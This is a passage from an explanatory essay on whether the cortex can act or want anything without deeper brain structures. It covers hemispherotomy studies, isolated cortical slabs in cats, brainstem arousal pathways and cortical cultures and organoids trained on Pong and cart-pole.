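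Studies of milder apathy also implicate both the cortex and the basal ganglia. *The neural correlates of apathy* (2023), a meta-analysis of brain scans from people with various conditions, linked apathy to shrinkage in the medial frontal cortex, right anterior cingulate cortex and left caudate, and to altered connections involving the putamen and pallidum. In *Neural correlates of pure apathy in multiple sclerosis* (2026), people who were apathetic but not depressed had more damage in the caudate and putamen, and also in the hippocampus and olfactory cortex.

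These maps are less precise than they look. According to *Network localization of functional and structural correlates of apathy in Parkinson's disease* (2026), earlier scanning studies of apathetic people with Parkinson's gave markedly inconsistent results, partly because the studies were small and apathy has several components. The patients with small, well-defined injuries provide better evidence for the loop, although there are few of them.

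### Reasoning without starting

If the loop account is right, the cortex does more than reason, and the basal ganglia alone don't supply the will to act. People also need the medial frontal cortex to start things. That doesn't make the cortex self-sufficient, since the professor started almost nothing even though his cortex looked intact.

He also still had a hypothalamus, amygdala and brainstem to supply hunger, emotion and arousal, and decades of experience of wanting things. A cortex without any of these would have even less to make it act. Such patients might therefore seem to show what Hawkins expects from a machine that copied only the cortex, which is knowledge without motives.

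The comparison is only partly right. The patients still had some goals, since the professor had a sense of what he ought to do and the businessman could play to win. A cortex that has already learned goals can apparently pursue them for a while if something prompts it to start. The businessman needed someone to suggest a game before he would play, but he then chose his own cards.

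## A cerebral hemisphere surgically cut off from the rest of the brain

The closest human equivalent of a cortex working alone comes from surgery for severe epilepsy. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections between one diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave most of that hemisphere's cortex in the skull with a working blood supply. The other hemisphere keeps its links to the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. The isolated hemisphere has lost nearly all its routes to the deeper structures, whereas the professor and the businessman had damage to one.

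An isolated hemisphere cannot control speech or movement, so researchers can't test it by asking questions. They rely on EEGs and brain scans instead. The EEGs look like those of deep sleep, but the scans show some of the same networks as in healthy people who are awake.

### What surgeons cut and what they leave

Surgeons originally removed the diseased hemisphere. The South African surgeon Krynauw published the first series of these operations for epilepsy in 1950, according to *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy* (Schijns, Delev and colleagues, 2024). Some patients later developed serious complications, including a build-up of fluid in the brain that could appear ten years or more after surgery. Theodore Rasmussen's team in Montreal then found they could remove less tissue, disconnect the rest and still control seizures well.

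Modern hemispherotomies remove very little brain tissue. Most patients are children whose seizures come from one hemisphere and do not respond to drugs. Common causes are a stroke around the time of birth, Rasmussen's encephalitis (a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere) and hemimegalencephaly (an abnormally large hemisphere). The review *Treatment of pediatric epilepsy* cites a study of 457 children in which 75 per cent became seizure-free. The operation weakens or paralyses the opposite side of the body and causes blindness on that side, but many of the children already have these problems.

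Surgeons reach the connections from above or from the side. *Vertical Hemispherotomy* describes the main steps of the approach from above:

1. The surgeon removes a small block of cortex near the top of the head to reach the lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled space inside the hemisphere.
2. From there, the surgeon cuts the rear part of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres.
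3. The surgeon cuts the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with deeper structures.
4. A vertical cut beside the thalamus separates it from the cortex.
5. The surgeon then cuts the front part of the corpus callosum.

The cut beside the thalamus also severs the internal capsule, which contains most of the fibres running between the cortex and the structures below it.

Surgeons remove more tissue when they operate from the side than from above. *Electrophysiological Sequelae of Hemispherotomy in Ipsilateral Human Cortex* (Hawasli, Chacko and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the side approach in which surgeons remove the amygdala, the hippocampus, the cortex of the insula and the strips of cortex that cover it. The approach from above can leave the amygdala and hippocampus attached to the isolated hemisphere. Some isolated hemispheres therefore contain more than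 cortex, although an amygdala left attached can no longer exchange signals with the hypothalamus or brainstem.

Some disconnected hemispheres also keep a connection to the outside world through the olfactory bulb, which carries signals from the nose. Its fibres bypass the thalamus and can survive the operation.

*Outcomes of Disconnective Surgery in Intractable Pediatric Hemispheric and Subhemispheric Epilepsy* explains that the isolated tissue stays alive because surgeons spare its arteries and veins. Without blood, brain cells die within minutes. Cortical cells can evidently survive for years without signals from the deeper parts of the brain.

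### A sleeping hemisphere in an awake child

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the EEGs of ten children before and after surgery in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large area at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording, and the second was made about 7 to 35 months after surgery.

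The children were awake for both recordings. They lay on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The researchers discarded every stretch of EEG that contained epileptic discharges and analysed the rest.

After surgery, slow waves of 0.5 to 2 hertz (cycles per second) became stronger in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The other hemisphere showed no significant increase.

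Colombo and colleagues also measured the spectral exponent, which describes the balance between slow and fast activity. An EEG is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and the slower ones are usually stronger. The relationship is roughly

P = c × f^β,

where *P* is the power (strength) of the waves at frequency *f*, *c* is a constant and *β* is the spectral exponent, which is negative. If *β* is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power. If *β* is −3, doubling the frequency reduces the power to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate more. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state, in which patients may open their eyes but show only reflexes. It depends on the balance of frequencies and not on the total power, so it is less sensitive to how much cortex a child has lost.

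The exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. To interpret this, the researchers compared it with recordings from 44 healthy children who had napped in a clinic. Non-REM sleep, which is sleep without rapid eye movements, ranges from stage N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest.

| Part of the cortex | Closest match in healthy children |
|---|---|
| Diseased side before surgery | Between waking and N1 |
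| The same side after surgery | Between N2 and N3 |
| Other side, before and after surgery | Waking |

Much of the cortex could therefore be in a state resembling deep sleep while the child was awake and watching cartoons. This state lasted as long as the researchers followed the children, almost three years in one case.

The isolated cortex was not asleep normally. It had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during normal non-REM sleep. Its slow waves were also smaller and longer than those of healthy sleepers, probably because the thalamus normally helps synchronize them across distant parts of the cortex. Colombo and colleagues did not record at night, so it is not known whether the isolated side changes when the rest of the brain falls asleep.

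The surgery separated the children's two hemispheres from each other, so both lost the signals they used to exchange. But only the hemisphere that had also lost its connections to the deeper structures slowed down. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the missing subcortical input was the main cause.

### Networks in the isolated hemisphere

Researchers use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to find regions whose activity rises and falls together, and they treat such regions as a network. The default-mode network includes the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the hemisphere's inner surface, and the medial prefrontal cortex at the front. It is more active when people daydream, remember or think about the future.

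In Paris, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgeons had disconnected the right hemisphere (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, 2020). One, aged 17, went to an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The other, aged four, was bilingual. One hemisphere with its deep structures is evidently enough for a great deal of thought and learning.

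Activity in each boy's two hemispheres was almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.03, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of the same ages. On the isolated side, activity in the cortex was also unrelated to activity in the thalamus. Average blood flow there was about 37 per cent of the healthy level in the older boy and 76 per cent in the younger. But the isolated cortex still had a default-mode network and networks for vision, hearing, movement and other functions.

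Blood vessels can create an apparent network, because both hemispheres share the same circulation. In the younger boy, activity in the isolated cortex seemed related to activity in the cerebellum, although surgeons had cut every route between them. The relationship disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein at the top of the brain. The networks within the isolated cortex remained after the same correction, so that vein cannot fully explain them.

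Blauwblomme and colleagues then used a computer program to estimate how conscious each of the older boy's hemispheres was. They had trained it on scans of 45 people with severe brain injuries, some in a vegetative state and others in a minimally conscious state, in which people sometimes respond in more complex ways, such as by following a command. The program gave the connected hemisphere a 96 per cent probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group and the isolated hemisphere a 65 per cent probability.

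We can learn little from these figures about how conscious the isolated hemisphere was. The program had only two categories, so it had to compare the healthy hemisphere of a teenager in high school with the brains of severely injured adults. Its estimate for the isolated hemisphere also still favoured the minimally conscious group. The researchers regard the result as only indicative.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned a larger group of 26 people after hemispherotomy in Bonn and compared them with 24 healthy people. Most patients' isolated hemispheres had too much damage in the regions that make up the default-mode network, so the researchers could analyse only eight.

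In these eight, activity in the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex still rose and fell together, and the researchers found no significant difference from healthy people in the strength of connections within the default-mode network. In healthy people, activity in some other parts of the cortex tends to fall when activity in this network rises. But this negative correlation was weaker in the isolated hemispheres, especially in temporal and upper frontal areas.

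Two of the 26 patients were also scanned before surgery, when each had one default-mode network spanning both hemispheres. One month after surgery, each hemisphere had a separate network in roughly the same places as before. By five months, one patient's isolated hemisphere had lost the connection with the medial prefrontal cortex.

Bauer and colleagues describe the positive connections in the isolated hemispheres as identical to those in healthy people, but eight patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also blurred the scans slightly to reduce noise, which can mix signals from the two hemispheres near the midline, where the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex lie. Mixing probably doesn't fully explain the connections they found, since the isolated network had no significant correlation with the opposite hemisphere.

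### Why both results can be true

Colombo and colleagues used EEG to measure waves lasting between half a second and two seconds, and the balance between these and faster waves. Bauer and colleagues used scans to measure changes in blood flow that took between about 12 seconds and nearly two minutes to rise and fall. An EEG can therefore show that the cortex is in a sleep-like state, while a scan of the same cortex shows which parts become more or less active together over a longer period.

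The networks seen on the scans also depend partly on fibres that connect parts of the same hemisphere. In the Paris patients, the surgeons cut the fibres leaving the hemisphere but spared the long bundles within it. Regions connected by these bundles could therefore still influence each other, even when the cortex was no longer awake.

Healthy brains show the same combination. According to Colombo and colleagues, these networks can persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and even coma. Nobody has yet published EEGs and scans from the same group of awake hemispherotomy patients, but the existing results do not contradict each other.

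The weaker negative correlations may be related to the slow waves. Colombo and colleagues point out that people who have had strokes can show both slow waves and a loss of these correlations, and that rodent studies have linked slow waves to abnormally strong connections within the default-mode network.

### Could the isolated hemisphere be aware?

In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether brain tissue could have conscious experiences if it received nothing from the outside world and could not act on it. They called such cases "islands of awareness". An isolated hemisphere is a better candidate than cortical tissue grown in a dish, because it developed in a person's body and had years of experience before the surgery, and it might be able to dream.

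Bauer and colleagues think that consciousness requires default-mode activity, and that an isolated hemisphere has this activity. They stress that this does not show that the hemisphere is conscious, because default-mode activity may not be enough for consciousness. They also suggest that any consciousness it has may be reduced, because of the weaker negative correlations.

However, it is uncertain whether consciousness requires this network. Bauer and colleagues cite evidence that its connections break down when people lose consciousness from brain injury or anaesthetics. Colombo and colleagues cite cases in which the network survives in unconscious people, and others in which psychedelic drugs disrupt it while people have vivid experiences. If all these findings are right, the state of the network doesn't reliably show whether someone is conscious.

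The EEG results count more strongly against awareness. During slow waves, many cortical cells repeatedly stop firing at the same time. This interrupts the complex interactions between regions that many researchers believe are necessary for consciousness. People woken from non-REM sleep are less likely to report a dream if their EEGs showed strong slow waves and little fast activity. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from N3 sleep reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time.

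But people sometimes report having had an experience during deep sleep. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have strong slow waves while they are awake and clearly conscious. Scalp EEGs can also miss activity in a small area. In people with disorders such as sleepwalking, electrodes inside the brain have picked up patches of wake-like activity that scalp recordings largely missed. Bayne, Seth and Massimini co-wrote the Colombo study, which concludes only that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

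Both teams suggest testing the isolated cortex more directly, by stimulating it with a magnetic pulse and recording how its electrical activity changes. The pulse usually causes a complex pattern of activity across many regions in a conscious brain, and the response tends to be simpler in an unconscious one. Colombo and colleagues also propose testing whether an isolated hemisphere that still receives signals from the nose can distinguish familiar smells from unfamiliar ones. This would be a rare chance to find out whether an isolated human cortex can still recognise anything.

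### Slabs of isolated cortex in cats

Animal experiments help explain why an isolated hemisphere produces slow waves. In 2000 Igor Timofeev, Mircea Steriade and colleagues worked with anaesthetised cats, cutting slabs of cortex about ten millimetres long and six wide free from the surrounding tissue. They left the slabs in place with their blood supply, then recorded from cells inside them and from the intact cortex nearby.

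The anaesthetised cats' intact cortex produced a regular slow wave slightly less than once a second. The slabs were silent most of the time, with pauses of up to a minute. Most produced a burst of activity two to six times a minute, each lasting between half a second and three seconds. In six other cats, the researchers isolated a whole fold of cortex, about 30 by 20 millimetres, and its activity was much closer to the intact cortex's regular slow wave.

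Timofeev and colleagues explained both the bursts and the effect of size with a model of how activity can start without any outside input:

1. Connections between cells occasionally release a little signalling chemical by chance. Each release raises the voltage of the receiving cell by about half a millivolt, far too little to make it fire.
2. Sometimes several releases affect the same cell at nearly the same time. Their combined effect opens sodium channels in the cell, which raises its voltage further until it fires.
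3. The cell excites its neighbours, and the activity spreads through the slab.
4. The chance releases become less frequent for a second or two after the burst and then gradually recover, which makes another burst possible.

A larger piece of cortex has more cells that could start a burst. Suppose that each cell has a small chance *p* of doing so in a given second. If there are *N* cells and they act independently, the chance that at least one starts a burst is

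1 − (1 − p)^N.

If *p* were one in 10,000, a piece with 1,000 cells would have about a 10 per cent chance of starting a burst each second, and one with 10,000 cells about a 63 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and in the researchers' own model *p* changes with the time since the last burst. But they show why a small slab can stay silent for a long time while a larger piece is active regularly. A human hemisphere is far bigger than any of these slabs, so its continuous slow waves are not surprising.

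Timofeev and others reported in 2014 that isolating slabs of cat cortex at first greatly weakened both their slow and fast rhythms. After about 30 hours the slow rhythm, which is typical of sleep, had nearly returned to normal, and it then lasted for weeks. The fast rhythms typical of waking did not recover. The cortex therefore seems able to compensate only partly for lost input.

### What wakes the cortex

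In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that the brainstem can wake the cortex. When they electrically stimulated points along the core of the brainstem and up into the thalamus in cats, the cats' EEGs changed from a sleep-like pattern to a waking one.

Bremer had thought that the brain stays awake because sensations keep reaching it, so an electrode might have woken the cortex by activating sensory nerve fibres. Moruzzi and Magoun ruled this out by damaging different parts of the midbrain. Damage to the sides and underside, where the main sensory fibres run, did not prevent the effect, but damage to the central core did. A separate system, which they called the ascending reticular activating system, therefore woke the cortex.

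Grady and colleagues point out that the stimulation was crude. It affected large parts of the brainstem and used 50 to 300 electrical pulses a second, much faster than most brainstem cells fire. It showed that the brainstem can wake the cortex, but not which cells normally do this or which route their signals take.

In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues compared the possible routes by destroying different structures in rats. They looked at the animals' behaviour, their EEGs and the amount of c-Fos, a protein made by recently active neurons, in their cortical cells.

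| Structure destroyed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nearly the whole thalamus | Normal amounts of sleep and waking, with a largely normal EEG except for missing spindles |
| Much of the basal forebrain | No response to gentle handling, an EEG with waves slower than 1 hertz, and little c-Fos in the cortex |
| The parabrachial nucleus and adjacent tissue in the upper brainstem | The same |

Fuller and colleagues also found that many cells in the parabrachial region send fibres to the basal forebrain and excite it. They concluded that the main route for waking the cortex runs from the parabrachial region through the basal forebrain to the cortex, largely bypassing the thalamus.

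Rats without a thalamus lost their sleep spindles but stayed awake. The missing thalamus can therefore explain why the isolated human hemisphere has no spindles, but not why it looks asleep.

The evidence against the thalamus is stronger than the evidence for this route. Fuller's team destroyed the basal forebrain and parabrachial region with a toxin that, according to Grady and colleagues, killed cells less selectively than intended. Grady and colleagues also know of no other report of coma after damage to the basal forebrain. Other teams had damaged the parabrachial nucleus on both sides to study taste or breathing and reported no comas. When researchers stopped cells in the parabrachial region from releasing their main excitatory chemical, mice were awake only slightly less than normal.

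Other experiments support a role for both structures. Activating cells in the parabrachial region has kept animals awake for several hours. Stimulating the basal forebrain produced a waking EEG even in cats left comatose by a cut through the midbrain. *Basal forebrain control of wakefulness and cortical rhythms* reports that switching on the basal forebrain cells that release GABA kept mice awake for long periods. Silencing these cells reduced waking by about 30 per cent, according to Grady and colleagues. That is far from a coma, so other cells must help keep the brain awake.

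### The hypothalamus and wakefulness

The hypothalamus was the first brain region researchers linked to wakefulness. During the epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, some patients slept for weeks or months, although doctors could usually rouse them, while others could hardly sleep. The Viennese neurologist Constantin von Economo examined the brains of patients who had died. He found damage at the back of the hypothalamus and in the upper midbrain in the sleepy patients, and at the front of the hypothalamus in the sleepless ones. In 1946 Walle Nauta made small knife cuts in the hypothalamus of rats and got similar results.

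The hypothalamus therefore contributes to both waking and sleeping. Cells towards the back make orexin and histamine, which promote waking, and doctors treat insomnia with drugs that block orexin's receptors. But losing either chemical hardly changes the total time spent awake. Damage to passing fibres probably explains part of the sleepiness that von Economo saw, as in the monkeys with burns in this area.

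Some parts of the hypothalamus are involved in both waking and drives. For example, activating GABA-releasing cells in the lateral hypothalamus can wake an animal and make it seek food, although silencing them does not cause lasting sleepiness. Cutting the cortex off from the hypothalamus therefore removes a source of both arousal and drives.

### What else the surgery removes

Hemispherotomy also removes almost all sensory input to the isolated cortex. This loss may contribute to the cortex slowing down, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cats and rats without a thalamus had also lost almost every sensory route to the cortex, yet they could still show a waking EEG. The isolated human hemispheres still had a sleep-like EEG months or years after surgery.

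However, people may depend on the thalamus more than rats do, and temporarily silencing the thalamus in cats strongly disturbs the rhythms of the cortex. The loss of the thalamus and the senses may therefore contribute to the slow waves, even if that loss alone does not cause them.

Disease is another possible cause. The children's diseased hemispheres were already slightly slower than the healthy ones before surgery, perhaps because of scarring, malformations or epilepsy. The type of disease can also matter. Hawasli and colleagues recorded directly from the cortex of five anaesthetised children before and after disconnecting it in the same operation. In three children who had had a stroke around birth, electrical activity became weaker at all frequencies. In the other two, who had hemimegalencephaly or Rasmussen's encephalitis, it became stronger at some of the lowest and highest frequencies.

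But disease cannot easily explain why activity in the same tissue became much slower after surgery in all ten of Colombo's patients. The change was similar whether a child's epilepsy came from a malformation or an injury around birth. Hawasli and colleagues also recorded within hours of the cut and under anaesthetics that affect the EEG, so their results are weak evidence of how the isolated cortex behaves later in an awake child.

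These studies are therefore good evidence that a human cortex needs input from below to stay awake. They do not show that it needs emotion, since the cortex can stay awake without much of the brain's machinery for fear or motivation. S.M. is awake without an amygdala, and the professor was awake with little desire to do anything. Grady and colleagues note that mice unable to make dopamine were awake and responsive even without L-dopa, although nobody has made long EEG recordings of them.

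An isolated hemisphere is never awake, so it cannot show whether an awake cortex would have any wants of its own. It often keeps its orbitofrontal cortex, but the value-signalling neurons there may do nothing useful without wakefulness. To test this, researchers would have to keep the cortex awake while removing its sources of drives and value. Nobody knows how to do that with a whole hemisphere, and supplying one waking chemical may not be enough. Acetylcholine could still produce a waking EEG in animals with a cut midbrain, but not when experimenters applied it directly to isolated cortex.

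## Cortical tissue grown in a dish

Unlike a surgically isolated hemisphere, which was part of a working brain for years, cortical tissue grown in a dish has never had a hypothalamus, an amygdala or a body. Any goals it has therefore cannot have come from deeper structures. Researchers have nevertheless trained such tissue to move a paddle in a video game and to balance a simulated pole, and several describe its behaviour as goal-directed.

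### How researchers grow it

The simplest kind is a culture, a thin layer of cells on a flat surface. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes cultures made by Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, and its academic partners. The researchers took cortex from mouse embryos, separated the cells and put about 800,000 of them on a chip covered with tiny electrodes that can both stimulate the cells and record from them. They also made human cultures by turning skin cells into stem cells and then into cortical neurons.

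The cultures contained neurons and supporting cells called astrocytes. Within two weeks the mouse neurons were firing in synchronised bursts, a little like the isolated slabs of cat cortex. Human neurons grown by the slower of two methods took about ten weeks to do so.

An organoid is a small ball of tissue that organises itself as it grows. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues started with clumps of 3,000 mouse stem cells and used chemicals to steer them towards becoming cortex. After 30 days the organoids had neurons typical of the upper and deep layers of the cortex, along with inhibitory neurons and astrocytes. Some young cells carried a marker of the medial ganglionic eminence, an embryonic region beneath the cortex that supplies many of its inhibitory neurons, so the tissue was not purely cortical.

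Cortical cultures and organoids normally have no dopamine neurons, and their only sensory input comes from electrodes. Other laboratories grow organoids that resemble the hypothalamus, thalamus or midbrain, but the experiments described here did not use them. Some researchers consider the lack of drives an advantage. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, a 2008 forerunner of this work, lists attention and behavioural drives among the confounding factors that a culture does not have.

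### Pong on a chip

Kagan and colleagues connected their cultures to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to hit a ball. They called the system DishBrain. It works like this:

1. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area tell the cells where the ball is. The choice of electrode indicates the ball's height, and the rate of stimulation, from 4 to 40 pulses a second, indicates how close it is.
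2. A computer measures activity in "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. Activity in one set of regions moves the paddle up, and activity in another moves it down.
3. If the paddle hits the ball, the electrodes all deliver the same stimulus at once, 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. Play then continues.
4. If the paddle misses, the cells receive four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarts in a random direction.

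The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies after the first five minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortical cells | 101 | Yes |
| Human cortical cells | 138 | Yes |
| Cortical cells that received no information about the ball | 42 | No |
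| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve either. The paddle driven by random noise moved most, so the cultures did not do better just by moving more.

The improvement was statistically clear but modest. After the first five minutes, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than all the controls. But the mouse cultures did not miss the opening serve significantly less often than a chip with no cells, and the human cultures did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits. The human cultures had also started worse than the empty chip, so part of their gain only brought them up to its level.

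A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the usual unpredictable stimulation. For others, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time before the ball restarted. For the rest, which got no feedback, the ball bounced back and play went on. Only the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved significantly during a session. Those whose stimulation stopped ended up somewhat better than those that got no feedback. The improvement did not clearly carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to learn the game again each time.

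### Learning without a reward

The cultures received nothing resembling food or dopamine, so it is not obvious why they should have improved. Kagan and colleagues explain it with the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of their co-authors. It holds that any system that maintains itself as something separate from its surroundings acts to keep its inputs unsurprising. Surprise here has a mathematical meaning. If the system's internal model gives an input the probability *p*, the surprise is

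−log₂ p.

An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10 bits. A brain cannot easily calculate surprise directly. Free energy is a related quantity that is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low.

A system can reduce its free energy by improving its predictions or by acting to make its inputs more predictable. In DishBrain, the cells can't learn to predict random stimulation, so they can reduce their free energy only by hitting the ball. On this account, the researchers can teach the cells without a reward because unpredictability serves as a punishment.

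Kagan and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the entropy of the cells' activity, which is roughly how varied and hard to predict it was. As they expected, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. But it ended up even higher when silence followed a miss, although the cells learned less from silence. They consider the results supportive but not conclusive.

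The signals after hits and misses differed in more than predictability. The signal after a hit was fast, brief and simultaneous, while the one after a miss was slow and lasted 40 times as long. Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* quotes the neuroscientist Takuya Isomura, who said it was not yet clear whether the neurons were responding to predictability or to some other aspect of the signals.

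Kagan and colleagues themselves mention a simpler mechanism, in which the stimulation after a hit may stabilise the connections between cells while the stimulation after a miss disrupts them. That could improve play even if the tissue had no preference. As an invented example, suppose that a culture has two possible states, and hits 80 per cent of balls in one and 40 per cent in the other. A hit leaves the state unchanged, and a miss puts the culture into either state with equal probability. On any given ball, it has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the good state (0.2 × 0.5) and a 30 per cent chance of leaving the bad one (0.6 × 0.5). It will therefore spend three quarters of its time in the good state and hit 70 per cent of balls, compared with 60 per cent if it spent equal time in each.

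### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the paper's title drew the most criticism. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Others were milder. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the work was "super cool" but that the neurons in the dishes showed simple circuit responses.

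Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the word "sentience" in a technical and deliberately modest sense. Their original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Similarly, a "belief" in this theory is only a probability distribution. The claim is fairly safe under that definition, but it implies nothing about whether anything feels good or bad to the tissue. Kagan also told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness.

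Critics also questioned whether the cells were playing a game. The NESS (2022), a neuroscience blog, described Pong as a metaphor that the researchers had added, and pointed out that they could have represented the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways. This objection applies more to the claim that the cells had goals than to the claim that they learned, because their activity could change in a lasting and useful way without the cells representing a ball or a paddle.

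A later experiment showed that improvement at Pong proves little by itself. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-filled polymer gel to the game. Electric fields move charged particles through the gel quickly, but the particles take much longer to spread out again, so past stimulation affects the gel's later responses. According to Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice*, the gel got about 10 per cent better at hitting the ball.

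The gel shows that a material can improve at a task without having any goal. It does not show that neurons learn in the same way, and Strong told SciTechDaily that the team had shown memory in the gel but still had to show learning. Strong and colleagues say that the gel's particles move so as to minimise free energy, but this is the physical free energy of chemistry, not the statistical kind in Friston's theory.

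### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues gave their organoids a harder task, called cart-pole. A pole stands on a simulated cart, and the controller has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 16 degrees.

The researchers first stimulated individual neurons to see which ones influenced which others. They then chose two neurons to receive information about the pole's angle, two whose firing would push the cart, and 5 to 12 others for training. If an organoid never balanced the pole for ten seconds in its first session, they picked different input and output neurons.

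The organoid received no training signal while it was balancing the pole. After an attempt, the software compared the average time of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the recent average was lower, it briefly stimulated some of the training neurons. The researchers compared three versions:

- no training signal
- random training, which stimulated five training neurons in random order
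- adaptive training, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm chose a pair of neurons, favouring pairs whose stimulation had previously led to longer balancing times

Each training cycle lasted 15 minutes. To count as proficient, an organoid's best attempts in a cycle had to beat a threshold of 20.5 seconds, which the researchers based on the top 1 per cent of results from a random computer controller.

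| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

These figures come from a draft released in December 2024. The total matches the data Robbins released in 2025, which cover 19 organoids and 432 cycles. *Cell Reports* has since published the study, and UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives success rates of 46 per cent for adaptive training and 4.5 per cent for random training. The 46 per cent appears to come from experiments that used adaptive training throughout. The difference between 22.8 and 4.4 per cent is still large, and it is a fairer comparison because the researchers alternated those conditions within the same experiments.

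UC Santa Cruz reports that the organoids' performance fell back to its starting level after the 45-minute rest that followed each cycle. David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, suspects that lasting improvement may require organoids that include several of the brain regions involved in animal learning.

Some of the learning also took place outside the tissue, because the algorithm recorded which signals had worked while the organoid changed in response to them. The result is still evidence that cortical tissue can adapt without dopamine, as Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved, argues. He adds that the tissue had "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue".

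### Doom, Braille and a robot dog

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. The character wandered down corridors and fired at enemies, but Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons played clumsily and the character often died. Kagan described this as "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning".

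It is unclear how much of the playing the neurons did. Software turned the game into electrical stimulation and the neurons' firing back into moves, and parts of that software could learn too. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) cites a warning from Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the code, that the software that interprets the firing tends to start determining the moves itself. Cole included settings that let others test whether the neurons make any difference. Until someone reports such a test, the video is much weaker evidence than the Pong or pole experiments.

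Other recent projects use organoids to process signals without testing whether the organoids learn. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* says that its experiment did not directly test learning. In *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, a four-legged robot's sensor detected obstacles about 25 centimetres away and triggered a fixed pattern of light pulses to a human cortical organoid. The researchers had chosen in advance which pattern would represent an obstacle.

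### Whose goal is it?

In all these experiments, people decide what counts as success and supply the signal that produces it. Kagan and colleagues call DishBrain's behaviour "externally defined", and Kagan said in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* that the set-up "compels" neurons to change their activity. The same theory predicts that the cells would have learned to miss the ball if the researchers had swapped the two kinds of feedback.

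The cortex of a living animal also depends on signals from elsewhere, so the outside signal given to the cultured tissue does not settle whether cortex can work without subcortical emotional structures. The electrodes could be seen as a crude replacement for the hypothalamus and dopamine neurons that motivate a hungry mouse to work for food.

Hunger makes a mouse eat, which keeps the mouse alive, including its hypothalamus and cortex. The feedback a culture receives has no such effect, because the culture gets the same nutrients whether it hits the ball or misses. A hungry mouse will also look for food it cannot see and press a lever hundreds of times to get it, whereas an organoid loses its skill during a short rest and has no other way of keeping the pole up. These tissues seem to acquire a temporary skill rather than a goal.

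### Predictability as a built-in drive

Cortical tissue might still have one goal of its own, if it does act to make its input predictable. Nobody trained the cultures to avoid random stimulation, and they had no subcortical structures that could have made it unpleasant. The tendency would therefore count as an innate drive, like hunger or pain, but a very general one. It would not favour food over danger, and a dark, silent room might satisfy it completely.

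Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that DishBrain's design may risk causing artificial suffering if its creators are right about how it works. But a system can avoid an input without feeling anything about it, and the disruption of connections after a miss would explain the results without a drive or a feeling.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could make the signals after a hit and a miss equal in strength, speed and length, so that they differed only in predictability. They could also play one culture's feedback to a second culture whose activity did not affect that feedback. If only the first culture improved, and did so with many kinds of predictable signal, that would be much better evidence that cortical tissue has a built-in drive.

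## Animals and children without a cortex

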